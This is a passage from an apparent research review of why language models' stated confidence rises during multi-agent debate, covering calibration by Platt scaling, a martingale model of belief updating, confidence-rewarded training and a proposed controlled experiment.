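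Applying a map in every round also changes the size of any rise. In the debates between different models, the average bet rose from 72.9% to 83.3%. If a Platt map turns 72.9% into 50%, its slope $a$ determines what 83.3% becomes.

| Slope of the map | 72.9% becomes | 83.3% becomes | Apparent rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 15.0 |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 7.7 |
| 0.25 | 50.0% | 53.8% | 3.8 |

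The debaters' bets are the same in each row. Overconfident models usually need a calibration slope well below 1, so their confidence will seem to rise less after correction even if their reaction to the debate hasn't changed. An even simpler correction would divide each bet by the sum of both sides' bets. The average would then be 50% in every round, and the escalation would disappear however the debaters behaved. To find out whether starting with lower confidence prevents the rise, researchers need to correct what the debaters see at the beginning and leave their later bets uncorrected.

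Lin and Hooi mainly wanted to raise accuracy, and calibration helped a little with that. Letting the models exchange uncalibrated stated confidences raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 points over debate without confidences, and calibrating them with Platt scaling added another 1.2. Some of the 2.4-point gain comes from how the system settles disagreements. With confidence scores, it picks the more confident model's answer instead of choosing one of the two at random.

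Platt scaling can change which of two models is more confident, because it is fitted separately to each model. On MMLU questions where GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 disagreed in the opening round, the model with the right answer had the higher token-probability confidence in 60.8% of cases without calibration and 66.8% with Platt scaling. Accuracy at the end of the debate was 80.1% without calibration and 83.5% with it. Calibration puts the models' confidence on a common scale, which helps in choosing between them but doesn't show whether debating raises their confidence.

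### Training agents to weigh each other's confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained the debating models. Five copies of a model debated for five rounds, each stating its confidence from 0 to 10. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and, through a log score, confidence that matched correctness. The training covered replies written after reading the other copies' answers, so a model could also learn how much weight to give the other copies' stated confidence.

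Their theory starts from a model of debate by Choi and colleagues (2025), in which each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. The agent's belief in the right answer is that answer's share of the total count. In each round, it adds one count for every answer it sees. If the total is $A$, the belief is $p$, and $N$ agents each give the right answer with probability $p$, the expected new belief is

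$$\frac{pA + pN}{A + N} = p.$$

Debate is therefore as likely to move the group away from the truth as towards it, in the sense that the two cancel out on average. Now suppose that agents weight each answer by its stated confidence, with an average weight of $w_1$ for right answers and $w_0$ for wrong ones. Ignoring random variation in the weights, the new belief is about

$$p\,\frac{A + N w_1}{A + N\bigl(p w_1 + (1-p) w_0\bigr)},$$

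which exceeds $p$ whenever $w_1 > w_0$. With $p = 0.6$, $A = 10$, $N = 5$, $w_1 = 0.8$ and $w_0 = 0.5$, the belief rises to about 0.627.

The condition concerns discrimination, meaning that agents are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Agents that meet it can benefit even if they are all far too confident. If every agent always states 95%, the weights are equal and the advantage disappears. It also disappears if every agent always states its true average accuracy, even though that would be perfectly calibrated.

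Choi and colleagues use "martingale" for a weakness of debate, while He and colleagues use it for an ideal. The two uses describe different points of view. Suppose a calibrated reasoner at 50% receives a signal that is right 80% of the time. Its belief in the true answer will become either 80% or 20%, and it considers the two equally likely, so it expects no change on average. Someone who knows the true answer expects the reasoner's belief in it to rise to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%, or 68%. A good debate should therefore move beliefs towards the truth without giving any debater reason to expect its own confidence to rise.

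The fairest comparison in the experiments is with models that had the same kind of training but no reward for calibrated confidence. Both versions began from a deliberately varied set of answers. Over six benchmarks, the confidence reward raised accuracy by an average of 2.0 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B. These gains show that useful confidence can improve a group's answers, but not whether stated confidence rose during the debates or would have risen without the other debaters' replies. Zhu and colleagues also rewarded calibration in the later rounds, so even if confidence stayed flat after training, that would not show what had made it rise before training.

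### How much of the opening confidence survives

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) examined how an agent's confidence before an exchange relates to its confidence afterwards. Three GPT-5.5 agents judged whether a text supported a claim. One was told to look for errors, one to defend the claim where possible and one to check details, but any of them could vote either way. They first judged independently, then read each other's arguments and judged again.

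Agents' confidence in the second round correlated much more strongly with their confidence in the first (0.69) than with whether they were right (0.10). Judgements given at 60% to 70% confidence were right 62.9% of the time, compared with only about 58% for those given at 90% or more.

However, a correlation can't measure escalation, because it doesn't show whether the group's confidence rose or fell overall. If every agent became exactly 10 points more confident, the correlation between the rounds would be 1. The result does show that the agents who start out most confident tend to stay the most confident, so any explanation of the final numbers has to include the starting point.

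In Ji's study, discrimination improved slightly from the first round to the second, with the AUROC rising from 0.535 to 0.606. Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with self-revision and found that discrimination was worse after debate. The two findings needn't conflict, because judging the same claim again without seeing the other agents' arguments might have raised Ji's AUROC as much or more.

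The second-round arguments added little. Ji measured how far each one was in meaning from everything in the first round, and the median distance was small, at 0.068. The agents all had the same evidence, so they could point out details that others had missed but could not bring in new facts. New evidence is therefore unlikely to explain a rise in confidence in such an exchange.

The accuracy results can't isolate the effect of debate either, as Ji acknowledges. The three agents were between 4.4 points less accurate and 8.5 points more accurate than a single judge, depending on the dataset, but that judge was a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. On the dataset with the 8.5-point gain, a reasoning model working alone was 1.3 points more accurate than the three agents. One experiment did vary whether the agents could see the previous round. On a set of claims from Wikipedia, they were right 83.6% of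 the time when they could and 78.8% when they couldn't. A test of escalation needs this kind of control, but the experiment measured accuracy, not confidence.

Calibrating debaters beforehand removes their initial overconfidence, but it doesn't show why their confidence later rises, because the opponent's text is only one of several possible causes. A direct test would vary both the starting confidence and the presence of an opponent. Some debaters would keep their usual confidence, and others would be trained until their average first bet was close to 50%. In each group, half would read an opponent's speeches and half would only write their own. The opponent's effect would be the rise in confidence among debaters who read an opponent's speeches minus the rise among those who didn't, measured on the raw bets. If this effect were equally large in both groups, calibration would lower the final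 bets without making debaters less responsive to the opponent. If it appeared only in the overconfident group, the high starting point would be part of the reason debate raises confidence.
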